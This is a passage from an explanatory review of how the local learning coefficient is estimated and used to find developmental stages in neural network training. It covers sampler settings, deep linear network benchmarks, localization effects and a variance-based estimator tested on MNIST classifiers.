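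The paper responds to the worry about settings by saying that once they are fixed, the rule finds the stages "without further human judgment". This prevents a researcher from nudging a single boundary towards a known event, such as the formation of induction heads, but a researcher could still try several settings and keep the ones that give the most sensible stages. The best protection against that is to apply the same settings to new training runs.

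### Sampling noise and other training runs

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times with different seeds. All five language models had stages LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split further. All five regression models had the same five stages. This is the best evidence in the paper that most of the boundaries are not accidents of a single run, but it only concerns the LLC curve. The detailed comparison with bigrams, n-grams and attention heads comes from one language model, and Hoogland and colleagues describe their interpretations as specific to that run.

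Training with different seeds also can't show whether a boundary comes from something all the runs share, such as the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The language models had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, about a tenth the size of GPT-2's. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because each bigram is much rarer with a larger vocabulary. The first boundary might be faint or absent in a model with a vocabulary of ordinary size.

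Stages with the same number can cover different changes in different models. At step 900, a one-layer version of the language model reached its best match with the bigram frequencies, started using positions and began to improve on n-grams, just as the two-layer model did. But this was the one-layer model's second boundary, because its LLC estimate had already peaked at about step 400 and then fallen. Hoogland and colleagues did not look closely at why it fell.

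Sampling noise also affects the LLC curve, because SGLD gives a slightly different estimate each time. The researchers made this noise less visible by resetting the random seed before each estimate, so that the sampler added the same sequence of noise and used the same batches of data at every checkpoint. The curve kept its overall shape but became smoother, mostly towards the end of training.

Using the same noise at every checkpoint is a sensible way to compare them, since an error that raises all the estimates equally cancels out. But it also hides part of the error that fresh noise would reveal as jaggedness, so a smooth curve isn't necessarily accurate. In the regression model, repeated estimates with different sampling seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, which is larger than the entire change of 3.56 in LR5. A trend over dozens of checkpoints can be real even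 if it is smaller than the error of one estimate, but it would be worth running the boundary rule separately for each sampling seed, particularly to see whether the small dip in LM3 always appears.

### Comparison with curvature

The LLC would be less useful if a simpler measure gave the same boundaries. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also computed the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, and its largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. Curvature and the LLC rose together at the start of LR2, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. By their count, three of the four boundaries did not show up in the Hessian measures.

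The LLC and the curvature are clearly different measures, as the theory predicts. It is less clear whether the LLC is better for finding stages, because the count is based on treating the LLC boundaries as correct. The turn in the curvature at step 20,000 counts as a mistake because the LLC has no plateau there, yet it comes shortly before step 23,000, when the model stopped improving on the later pairs. That may be a coincidence, but a fair comparison would score both measures against behavioural changes identified without using either.

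The ordinary loss is another baseline. Hoogland and colleagues note that two of the regression model's boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are clearly visible in the loss curve. The LLC added only the boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000, and they found no change in the model during the stage that starts at 320,000. The language model is better evidence for the LLC's usefulness, because its loss curve shows no clear plateaus.

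### What would count as a failed match

The paper's main evidence that the stages are meaningful is that they agree with changes in the model's behaviour. The researchers found the stage boundaries first, then searched a range of measurements for changes that coincided with them. The more easily that search could have failed, the stronger the evidence is.

Some agreement with the stages is guaranteed, because they cover the whole run and anything the model learns must fall within one of them. Even a close match with a boundary can happen by chance. Suppose that the turning points of irrelevant measurements fall at random between steps 100 and 50,000, spread evenly in log time, and that a turning point within 20% of a boundary counts as a match. Each measurement then has about a 6.5% chance of matching the boundary at step 17,000, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent measurements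 matches it is 74%.

Bigrams, n-grams and induction heads were natural things to check, given earlier work on the same kind of model. They also appeared in a plausible order, with the model using first one token, then a few, then the whole text. Hoogland and colleagues reported finding nothing for LM5 or LR5, which suggests that they did not keep searching until every stage had a label.

But they didn't treat those two stages as failures either. They wrote that their measurements may have missed some developments, and that others may be too small to show in the LLC. Both statements are reasonable, but together they mean that a mismatch between stages and observed changes, in either direction, would not count against the method.

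A stricter test would specify in advance the measurements, the size of change that matters, and the permitted gap in time between a change and a stage boundary. The four additional language models would suit this test. If the first plateau comes earlier in one run and later in another, the point of closest match with the bigram frequencies should shift with it. A change whose timing did not shift with the plateau would count as a failed match. Randomly placed boundaries would provide a control by showing how often the same measurements agree with a boundary by chance.

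Hoogland and colleagues have a good argument for accepting some of this looseness. A progress measure, a number that tracks the gradual formation of a mechanism, usually requires someone to understand the mechanism first. For example, nobody would compute a score for induction heads without knowing that they exist. The LLC requires no such knowledge, so it could point researchers to a change they had not thought to look for. In these two models, however, most of the changes that the researchers matched to stages were already familiar. The method has yet to show its main advantage. It could have done so with LM5 and LR5, but nobody could interpret those stages.

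### Principal components and random walks

The 2024 version of the paper used a second method to check the boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at each checkpoint, which let them represent training as a path through a space with a huge number of dimensions. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the data vary most, and plotted the path along two of these directions at a time. The plots showed smooth curves with pronounced turns, some of which the researchers interpreted as signs of developmental milestones.

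But random walks look similar. In a 2018 paper, Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed that the principal components of a long random walk in many dimensions follow cosine waves. Over a walk of length T, the first component is proportional to cos(πt/T) and the second to cos(2πt/T). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which bends most sharply halfway through the walk, although nothing special happened then.

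In a random walk, component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first three account for 61%, 15% and 7%. The first three components of the language model's path accounted for 56%, 15% and 7%. These shares are no evidence against training being a random walk, but they don't show that it is one, because other gradual processes can produce similar figures.

Hoogland and colleagues called the wave-like curves "the null hypothesis" and said that a turning point alone is not evidence of an important event. They counted a turn only if it occurred at the same time and around the same centre in the plots of all three pairs of components, and they called such a point a "form". This requirement excludes the example above, because halfway through a random walk the plot of the first component against the third is nearly straight.

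The language model showed two forms, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the stage boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The second match has better support than timing alone, because the outputs at the centre of that form were unusually extreme for text that repeats an earlier pattern, as one would expect if the model was learning induction at the time.

The regression model's four forms matched its stage boundaries less well. The researchers counted the form at step 2,500 as support for the boundary at 1,000, and the one at 106,100 as support for the boundary at 126,000. Another form, at step 168,900, had no boundary near it, and the boundary at 320,000 had no corresponding form. The researchers suggested that LR4 might contain a substage, rather than counting the extra form as a mismatch.

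The published version leaves out this method and uses the LLC to draw the boundaries. Its claims are also more modest. The 2024 abstract said that in-context learning emerges in "discrete developmental stages", and *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* said that the results validated a major prediction of singular learning theory. A later version of the paper was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The final title replaces "Drives" with "and", and the final abstract calls the findings "suggestive evidence" of a link. Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in the model. An experiment on LM3 could begin to test this by preventing the previous-token heads from forming and checking whether the LLC still dips.

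## Deep linear networks: testing the complexity estimate where the answer is known

The stage boundaries in the two small transformers depend on LLC estimates, and nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. Deep linear networks are among the few networks whose exact LLC mathematicians have derived, so researchers use them to test the estimation procedure.

### How sampling gives an estimate

The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss near a checkpoint w*, where n is the number of training examples and β is a setting called the inverse temperature. The average weights each parameter by e^(−nβx), where x is the amount by which its loss exceeds the checkpoint's, so parameters with a high loss count for little. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC, this average equals λ/(nβ), so the estimate equals λ. To keep the average local,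 Lau and colleagues also multiply each weight by exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2), where γ is the localization strength.

SGLD produces parameters with roughly these weights. In symbols, each step changes the current parameters w by

Δw = (η/2) × [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √η × noise,

where η is the sampler's step size, the gradient comes from a small batch of data, and the noise is a fresh standard normal number for each parameter.

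The inverse temperature β controls how far the sampler moves into regions of higher loss. The value recommended in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. Hoogland and colleagues found such high values awkward because the steps have to shrink as nβ grows, until the gradient dominates the noise and the sampler needs larger batches and longer chains. They instead used nβ = b/log b, where b is the batch size. For their language model, b was 100, so nβ was 21.7. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) also uses other temperatures because the sampler behaves better at them, and examines how this changes the estimates.

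At a low nβ, the sampler measures volume at larger losses, further from the limit that defines the LLC. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) write that the main error lowers the estimate by about (m − 1)/log(nβ), where m is the multiplicity. The loss w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so the estimate would be about 0.39 even at nβ = 10,000. Cullen and colleagues suggest estimating λ at several temperatures and extrapolating.

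The remaining settings control the length and number of sampling runs, called chains. Researchers discard the first part of each chain, the burn-in, because the sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes time to spread out. Averaging several chains reduces random error, and the spread between them shows how large that error is. The spread does not reveal an error that all the chains share, such as one caused by γ.

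### What goes wrong in a loss trace

Researchers check a chain by plotting its loss at every step, which they call a loss trace. In a good trace, the loss climbs from the checkpoint's value and then fluctuates around a steady level. There are several ways for this to fail:

- **Divergence.** If the steps are too large, the sampler overshoots the valley by more each time. The loss spikes, and the program may return "not a number" (NaN).
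- **No convergence.** If the loss is still climbing when the chain ends, a longer chain would give a higher estimate.
- **Escape.** The sampler may find its way to a region with a lower loss than the checkpoint. The estimate can then be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. This happens more easily at checkpoints that are not minima.
- **Freezing.** If the steps are too small, the sampler barely moves and the estimate is close to zero.

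A higher γ helps prevent escapes, and Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10. But if γ is too high, the sampler hardly leaves the checkpoint, and the estimate can be badly wrong even when the trace looks normal.

### A valley with one parameter

The simplest case shows how large this error can be. Take the loss L = aw²/2, where a is the curvature and the minimum is at zero. Its LLC is 1/2 for any positive a. The sampler's weights form a bell curve with variance 1/(nβa + γ), and the average loss is a/2 times this variance. The estimator therefore returns

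λ̂ = (1/2) × nβa/(nβa + γ).

With nβ = γ = 100, the estimate is 0.25 for a = 1 and about 0.005 for a = 0.01. The estimate for the shallow direction is a hundredth of the correct value, as though the direction were almost completely flat. The same settings also underestimate the LLC of the loss w⁴, which has no curvature at its minimum. They give about 0.02, while the true value is 1/4.

These figures assume perfect sampling, so longer chains would not improve them. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) treats the width of the sampled region, 1/√γ, as part of what the procedure measures, not just a way to keep the sampler stable. Here the width is 0.1, and within that distance the loss in the shallow direction rises by only 0.00005. For many purposes it is reasonable to call such a direction unused. The estimate may then describe the network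 well at that scale, but it isn't the theoretical LLC.

The step size adds another error. For this loss, steps of size η multiply the estimate by 1/(1 − ηP/4), where P = nβa + γ, and the sampler diverges once ηP reaches 4. With a = 1 and the settings above, P is 200, so a step size of 0.01 doubles the estimate from 0.25 to the true value of 0.5. Tuning the step size until the estimate is correct would therefore make the two errors cancel without removing either.

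### Why deep linear networks have exact answers

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with no nonlinear operation between them. Its output is W_N⋯W₂W₁x, where N is the number of layers, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. But many different sets of matrices have the same product, so the loss has a complicated set of minima. These minima are the solutions of polynomial equations, which mathematicians can analyse exactly.

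Even a tiny network can have minima that compute the same function but have different LLCs. Suppose the product of two 2×2 weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, should be zero, so that the network outputs zero for every input. If W₁ is zero and W₂ is the identity matrix, all four entries of W₁ have to stay at zero, and the LLC is half of four, or 2. If both matrices are zero, the largest family of solutions passing through that point has five dimensions out of eight, which leaves three constraints and an LLC of 3/2.

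In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among all the optimal parameters of such a network. When every layer has width d and the target matrix has rank r, it is approximately

λ ≈ rd − r²/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N).

A deep linear network with ten layers of width 1,000 has 10 million parameters. Its learning coefficient is about 275,000 if the target is zero and about 444,000 if the target has rank 500, compared with 5 million for half the parameter count.

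In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) compared SGLD estimates with Aoyagi's values for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. The two agreed closely, although some chains diverged. On a small nonlinear network, SGLD also agreed almost exactly with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. That comparison tests the effect of using small batches, but not the effect of localization. The linear test was also incomplete, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC of any optimal point, whereas Furman and Lau tested randomly chosen optimal points. They expected the LLC at those points to be close to Aoyagi's value but did not know its true value at each one.

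### The benchmark and its five samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed this gap by constructing points whose exact LLC they knew instead of training the networks. For a "special" point, which has the lowest possible LLC, they started with matrices that had ones on part of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then applied random changes of basis between the layers, which alter the parameters but not the LLC. The networks came in four size classes of roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters, and the largest had up to 40 layers.

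They also constructed "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate. Calculating the LLC at these points requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which become too numerous in larger networks, so this part of the benchmark stops at about 10,000 parameters.

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one chain of 50,000 steps per estimate and discarded the first 90%. They used a million data points, the theoretical β of 1/log n, and γ = 1. The five samplers differ in how they move:

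- SGLD uses the same step size for every parameter.
- RMSPropSGLD divides each parameter's step size by the recent typical size of its gradient, a technique called preconditioning.
- AdamSGLD does the same and also averages recent gradients.
- SGHMC gives the sampler momentum, with a fixed amount of friction.
- SGNHT also uses momentum, but adjusts the friction as it runs.

The quadratic loss suggests why preconditioning should help. A single step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes the sampler very slow to explore the shallow ones. RMSPropSGLD takes longer steps for parameters with small gradients.

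The errors depended on both the size of the network and the kind of point:

| Sampler | Small networks, generic points | Small networks, special points | 1 million to 100 million parameters, special points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low, more scattered | Near-zero average error only at step sizes where many chains diverge |
| RMSPropSGLD | Too high, little scatter | At most slightly too high, more scattered | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
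| AdamSGLD | Too high, little scatter | At most slightly too high, more scattered | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
| SGHMC | Accurate | Similar accuracy, more scattered | Less accurate and more scattered than the preconditioned samplers |
| SGNHT | Accurate | Similar accuracy, more scattered | Less accurate and more scattered than the preconditioned samplers |

The advantage of the two preconditioned samplers was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, but smaller at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size, its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count by orders of magnitude, while AdamSGLD gets worse gradually and its loss traces show little sign of the problem. Other researchers also use RMSProp preconditioning, for example in *Stagewise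 Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026).

The overestimates at generic points have no known explanation, and nobody can check whether they persist in large networks. The comparison between generic and special points used the step size at which each sampler was most accurate on average, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the answers. Without known answers, researchers look for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changes. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) calibrated their sampler this way in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. A plateau is good evidence that the step size no longer matters, but it does not reveal the error from γ. In the quadratic example with a = 0.01, if the chain is long enough, every sufficiently small step size gives the same wrong value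 of 0.005.

### Missing convergence guarantees

No existing theorem explains why any of these samplers should succeed. The standard proofs for SGLD require that the gradient grow at most linearly with distance from some fixed point. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N. Its gradient has degree 2N − 1, so the condition holds only for a single layer, where the minimum is not degenerate.

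Mathematicians had also shown earlier that samplers of this type diverge when the gradient grows faster than that. For example, with the loss w⁴, nβ = 100, a step size of 0.001 and no localization, the gradient part of each step changes w by −0.2w³. Starting from w = 1, one step gives 0.8, which is closer to the minimum. But starting from w = 4, the steps give −8.8, then about 127, then about −414,000. The noise has some chance of pushing w far enough from the minimum for this to happen, so a long enough run will fail.

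In practice, a sampler that starts at the minimum may almost never get that far during a run of ordinary length. So the divergence results don't contradict the benchmark, but nobody has turned this intuition into a guarantee. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard why local sampling succeeds as an open problem, and think the solution depends on understanding which region a chain effectively explores. Watanabe's proof that the estimator approaches the true LLC as the dataset grows doesn't apply here, because it assumes a bounded region of parameters, while the pull from γ only makes distant parameters unlikely.

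### Dependence on the localization strength

The effect of γ is also large in trained nonlinear networks. When Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's settings on one trained network, the estimates differed by orders of magnitude and had a log-linear relationship with γ at every step size they tried. The quadratic formula gives a reason to expect such strong dependence, because once γ is much larger than nβa in every direction, increasing γ tenfold cuts the estimate almost tenfold.

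Published settings vary enough for this to matter. In the quadratic formula, a direction with curvature γ/(nβ) counts for half of its true value, and steeper ones count for more:

| Study | nβ | γ | Curvature that counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock and Hoogland | about 72,000 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Cullen and colleagues | 30 | 5 | 0.17 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of about 12,000 between the first and last rows, and the studies also use different loss functions. If one paper reports an LLC of 50 and another reports 80, we can therefore infer almost nothing about which network is more complex. Settings can also differ within a paper. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses γ = 5 in one experiment and γ = 1 in three others, with chains of 400 to 2,000 steps.

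Cullen and colleagues advise researchers to keep the settings fixed when comparing estimates. They treat their own absolute values as meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the estimator. This is good advice, but it does not guarantee the right order. Suppose that network A has 10 directions with curvature 1 and network B has 40 directions with curvature 0.01, and that all their other directions are completely flat. With nβ = 100 and perfect sampling, the estimates would be:

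| γ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| True LLC | 5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The order reverses between γ = 1 and γ = 10, the two ends of the range that Lau and colleagues recommend. If A and B were two checkpoints of one run, the estimated LLC would rise at one setting and fall at the other. A researcher could detect this by repeating the estimates at several values of γ. If the order changes, the researcher can conclude that the networks differ in how their complexity depends on scale.

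Hitchcock and Hoogland tested ordering by counting how often a sampler ranked two networks correctly. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did best in the larger classes, and they ranked networks well even at step sizes too small for accurate estimates. This is encouraging if only the shape of the LLC curve matters. But the paired networks had different widths, depths and target ranks, so their LLCs can easily differ by tens of thousands. Ranking neighbouring checkpoints is much harder. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the LLC fell by 1.57 in stage LM3 after rising by 49, so the drop was about 3% of the rise.

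### From linear networks to transformers

The linear results are worth taking seriously for two reasons. A sampler that fails on a linear network of 10 million parameters is unlikely to be reliable on a transformer of the same size. Transformers also contain some of the same degeneracy. An attention head's scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other, as in neighbouring layers of a linear network.

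However, linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy. At every optimal point, their LLC is exactly half the number of constraints, as in the example with 2×2 matrices. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that in general this is only an upper limit. The loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has two constraints, since both parameters must be zero, but its LLC is 1/2 instead of 1. The benchmark contains no minima of this kind, where localization can cause large errors even when the loss is steep further out.

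Cullen and colleagues provide some evidence from nonlinear networks. They derived a formula for the LLC of two-layer networks that square their hidden values, trained such networks to add modulo a prime p, and estimated the LLC at the end of training. The formula predicts λ = K(3p − 1)/2 for K hidden neurons, and the estimates did grow linearly with both K and p. However, an estimator that was wrong by a constant factor would also show linear growth. The formula also implies that these networks are barely degenerate, since they have 3pK parameters and the predicted LLC is only K/2 below the classical value of 3pK/2.

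For transformers, researchers can test only whether estimates are consistent. Hitchcock and Hoogland trained a four-layer transformer without MLP layers and estimated the LLC of individual attention heads throughout training, varying only the parameters of the head being measured. For the one head they show, RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned NaN, whereas SGLD could return a plausible number. This makes RMSPropSGLD the safer choice, but similar curves across step sizes don't show that the estimates are accurate.

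The errors at generic and special points matter particularly for developmental work because a network's degeneracy changes during training. SGLD's estimates were accurate at the less degenerate points and too low at the more degenerate ones. RMSPropSGLD's were too high at the less degenerate points and nearly right at the more degenerate ones. If transformers behave similarly, both samplers would exaggerate a fall in the LLC as a network became more degenerate, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

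The benchmark also used much more sampling than the best-known transformer results. Hoogland and colleagues took 200 steps per chain at nβ = 21.7 for their language model, compared with 50,000 steps per chain at nβ ≈ 72,000 for the linear networks. A more relevant test would run the samplers with the transformer settings on pairs of linear networks whose true LLCs differ by only a few per cent.

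## Checkpoints in mid-training: measuring a network that has not settled

In the tests on deep linear networks, the sampler started at a minimum of the loss or at the end of a long training run. Most checkpoints in a developmental study come from earlier, when the loss is still falling. The LLC is undefined at these checkpoints because the volume of nearby low-loss parameters does not shrink to zero with the tolerance. On a slope, about half of the nearby parameters have a lower loss than the checkpoint, and they count towards the volume however small the tolerance is.

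The estimation procedure measures how far the average loss on the sampler's path lies above the checkpoint's loss, and it still returns a number for an unfinished network. But the sampler, SGLD, is gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint, so running it from an unfinished network partly continues the training. The average loss can then fall below the checkpoint's, which makes the estimate negative.

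Lau and colleagues had to deal with this when they tracked ResNet18, an image classifier, through training at different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. They tuned the sampler once for each set of runs and removed negative or divergent estimates by hand. They say that such cases were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. That is reassuring about the average curves, but the removed estimates were probably not a random sample, because the steepest checkpoints are the most likely to give negative estimates.

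### The estimate on a plain slope

Cai uses a simple example to show what the estimator measures away from a minimum. Suppose the loss near the checkpoint is an exact slope, L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g·x, where x is the displacement and g is the gradient. This surface has no curvature at all. Write t for nβ and h for the localization radius, which is 1/√γ. The sampler then weights each displacement by

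exp(−t g·x − |x|²/(2h²)).

Completing the square turns the exponent into −|x + th²g|²/(2h²) plus a constant. The sampled displacements therefore form a bell curve with its centre at −th²g, downhill from the checkpoint, and a standard deviation of h in every direction. The average change in loss is g·(−th²g) = −th²|g|², and multiplying by t gives the usual estimate:

λ̂ = −t²h²|g|².

With t = 100, a radius of h = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.5, the estimate is −25. Halving the radius gives −6.25, and reducing it to 0.01 gives −0.25. These estimates don't measure degeneracy, because they depend only on the gradient and the sampler's settings.

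The example also shows why strong localization steadies the estimates. A short radius keeps the sampler from running far downhill. On a surface that has both a slope and some curvature, Cai finds that for a small enough h the usual estimate is approximately

th² × (C/2 − t|g|²),

where C is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The estimate is positive as long as C is more than 2t|g|². It will also tend to change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next if the slope and the curvature do. But in this limit it is a mixture of slope and curvature, and the main attraction of the LLC was that it does not measure curvature.

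The settings behind the five-stage result for the small language model are fairly close to this limit. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives γ as 100 in the text and 200 in a table. Even the lower figure is ten times the top of the range that Lau and colleagues recommend. With γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute half of its true value. Directions with much less curvature contribute roughly in proportion to their curvature.

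A direct check would compare the LLC curve with the trace of the Hessian. The regression model passed this check because its two curves moved in opposite directions for part of training. The paper does not make the comparison for the language model.

### Using the variance instead of the average

In 2019, Toru Imai proposed an estimator that uses the variance of the loss instead of its average. Under the same volume law, the volume of parameters with excess loss below x is proportional to x^λ, so the excess losses of the sampled parameters have a density proportional to x^(λ−1)e^(−tx). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/t and variance λ/t². The usual estimator multiplies the mean by t, and Imai's multiplies the variance by t². Both give λ at a minimum of the loss, if t is high enough and localization causes no distortion.

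The variance needs no baseline because subtracting the same number from every loss does not change how much the losses vary. The usual estimator multiplies any error in the baseline by t, so at t = 10,000 an error of 0.001 changes the estimate by 10. When a checkpoint is on a slope, its own loss is higher than the lowest loss in the neighbourhood, which is unknown, so the obvious baseline is wrong by an unknown amount.

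The slope still affects the estimate after the baseline is removed. In the linear example, the loss varies by g·x, whose variance is h²|g|². The variance-based estimate is therefore +t²h²|g|², the usual estimate with the opposite sign. With the numbers above it would be +25, which looks like a reasonable LLC and could mislead a researcher who takes a negative estimate as the warning sign.

The variance-based estimate is also more sensitive than the usual one to noise from small batches. Researchers rarely compute the loss on the whole dataset at every step of the sampler. Lau et al. and Hoogland et al. both reuse the loss on the small batch the sampler has just used for its gradient. Some batches are harder than others, so the measured loss varies even when the parameters stay the same. This noise mostly cancels out in an average, but it increases the variance, which the estimator then multiplies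 by t².

Cai measures the noise separately and subtracts it. At each set of parameters that the sampler visits, the procedure evaluates the loss on N fresh batches and records their mean and their variance, s². The noise in the mean has a variance of about s²/N, so the corrected estimate is

t² × (variance of the means − average of s²/N).

For a given path of the sampler, this is on average exactly t² times the variance that noiseless losses would have, provided the batches are independent of those that determine the sampler's moves.

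Cai tested the correction on two toy losses, u² and u²v², for which λ is known to be 1/2. The test used t = 10,000 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each evaluation. With 64 evaluations per point, the noise alone adds 10⁸ × 0.000004/64 = 6.25 to the estimate. The uncorrected estimates were 6.83 and 6.68, and the corrected ones were 0.58 and 0.43. The usual estimator gave about 11 on both problems when its baseline was the lowest noisy loss along the path, because the lowest of tens of thousands of noisy values is almost always too low.

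### Five networks trained on handwritten digits

Cai then applied the estimators to small image classifiers. The experiment used five networks with different seeds, trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. At each checkpoint, Cai ran the sampler five times with t = 10,000 and computed all the estimates from the same paths. These are the averages over the five networks at selected checkpoints:

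| Epoch | Training loss | Usual estimate | Raw variance estimate | Corrected variance estimate | Noise as share of raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | −15,513 | 5,709 | 4,650 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0.79 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 8 | 0.25 | −3 | 2,041 | 303 | 85.1% |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

The first row shows how far the sampler can drift from an unfinished checkpoint. Dividing −15,513 by t gives −1.55, so the average loss on the sampler's path was about 0.75, compared with 2.30 at the checkpoint. Ordinary training took more than a full epoch to reach a loss that low, so the sampler had in effect trained the network it was supposed to measure. The usual estimate stayed negative through epoch 8.

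The three curves also have different shapes. Apart from small fluctuations, the usual estimate rises and the raw variance estimate falls throughout training. The corrected estimate falls by about 87% from epoch 1 to its lowest point, which comes between epochs 37 and 49 depending on the network, and then rises by 28% to 39%. A rule that puts stage boundaries at peaks and valleys would put one near epoch 40 in the corrected curve and none in the other two.

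The rebound does not appear in the raw curve because the noise was shrinking at the same time. Between epochs 40 and 100, the noise term fell by 290 and the corrected estimate rose by 48, so their sum, the raw estimate, fell by 242. The raw estimate fell and the corrected one rose in all five networks. The averages also show these opposite trends when the comparison starts at any epoch from 30 to 60.

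Cai repeated the measurement at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with four localization radii. The corrected estimate fell and then rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius. This is good evidence that the rebound does not come from a single lucky run, but it isn't 20 independent confirmations, because the same five networks appear four times. The average results also vary a lot with the radius:

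| Radius, relative to the main setting | Corrected estimate at epoch 40 | Change in corrected estimate, epochs 40–100 | Change in raw estimate, epochs 40–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | +5.5 | −346 |
| 1 | 180 | +48 | −242 |
| 2 | 463 | +101 | −8 |
| 4 | 840 | +53 | +76 |

At the largest radius, the raw estimate also rose, so the correction no longer changed the direction of the trend. The corrected rise there was also smaller than its standard deviation across networks (74). The noise share at epoch 40 ranged from 88.2% at the smallest radius to 62.5% at the largest, so the 77.5% figure is specific to one set of settings and can't be applied to other experiments.

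### What the correction leaves unsolved

The correction deals only with noise in the evaluation of the loss. It cannot fix a path that misrepresents the intended distribution, for example because the steps were too large, the chain was too short or the gradients came from small batches. On the toy loss u², a step size that Cai considers reasonable moves the correct answer for the sampled path from 0.50 to 0.55, and doubling the step size moves it to 0.62. The correction recovers these shifted values, not the original 0.50.

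The dependence on h is more serious. In the earlier example of a valley with one parameter, with t = γ = 100, the usual estimate was 0.25 for a curvature of 1 and about 0.005 for a curvature of 0.01, when the correct value was 0.5 in both cases. The variance-based estimate in this example is twice the square of the usual one, which gives 0.125 and about 0.00005. Switching to the variance therefore removes the baseline but makes the estimate even less sensitive to shallow directions.

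The radii in the MNIST experiment were large. At each checkpoint, Cai set h to the typical size of a parameter multiplied by the relative radius in the table above. The sampler moved about as far as the pull towards the checkpoint allowed, so at the main setting it typically changed each parameter by as much as its own size. The average loss at epoch 40 still rose by only about 0.025, which suggests that most of this movement was in directions that barely affect the output. Even so, it is hard to call a neighbourhood this large local.

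Tying h to the size of the parameters may also have produced part of the rebound. At epoch 40, doubling the radius multiplied the corrected estimate by about 2.6. If the estimate depends on the radius in the same way between those two settings, growth of just under a fifth in the size of the parameters between epochs 40 and 100 would alone have been enough to produce the whole 27% rise in the average. Cai's program logged the radius at every checkpoint, so this growth would be easy to check. Repeating the measurement with the same absolute radius at both epochs would be a more direct test.

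Cai tested whether the rebound remains after the slope's contribution is removed. Cai computed the gradient at the checkpoint from the full dataset, used it to predict the linear part of each change in loss, and subtracted that part before taking the variance. The late rise then appeared in only 3 of the 20 combinations. The linear part and the remainder are strongly correlated along the sampler's path, so this subtraction does not cleanly separate slope from curvature, and Cai does not treat it as doing so. Still, the result means that the rebound is not yet evidence of a change in degeneracy. Cai calls the corrected estimate a diagnostic at a stated scale, not an LLC.

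The procedure also requires a lot of computation. With the listed settings of 100,000 sampler steps and 512 batches of 64 images per step, a single estimate required about 3.3 billion image evaluations, compared with 6 million in the entire training run. Evaluating only the steps that count towards the estimate would save 30%, and a smaller N would save much more but make the correction less precise.

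### Stable estimates in practice

Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC throughout training, but they say that their checkpoints are typically not minima and that it is surprising for the procedure to work at all far from a minimum. Their empirical defence is that, with strong enough localization, they obtained stable estimates throughout training, and that Chen and colleagues had earlier obtained sensible ones in small autoencoders. They suggest that the procedure might be giving the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the checkpoint, but they leave finding that function to future work.

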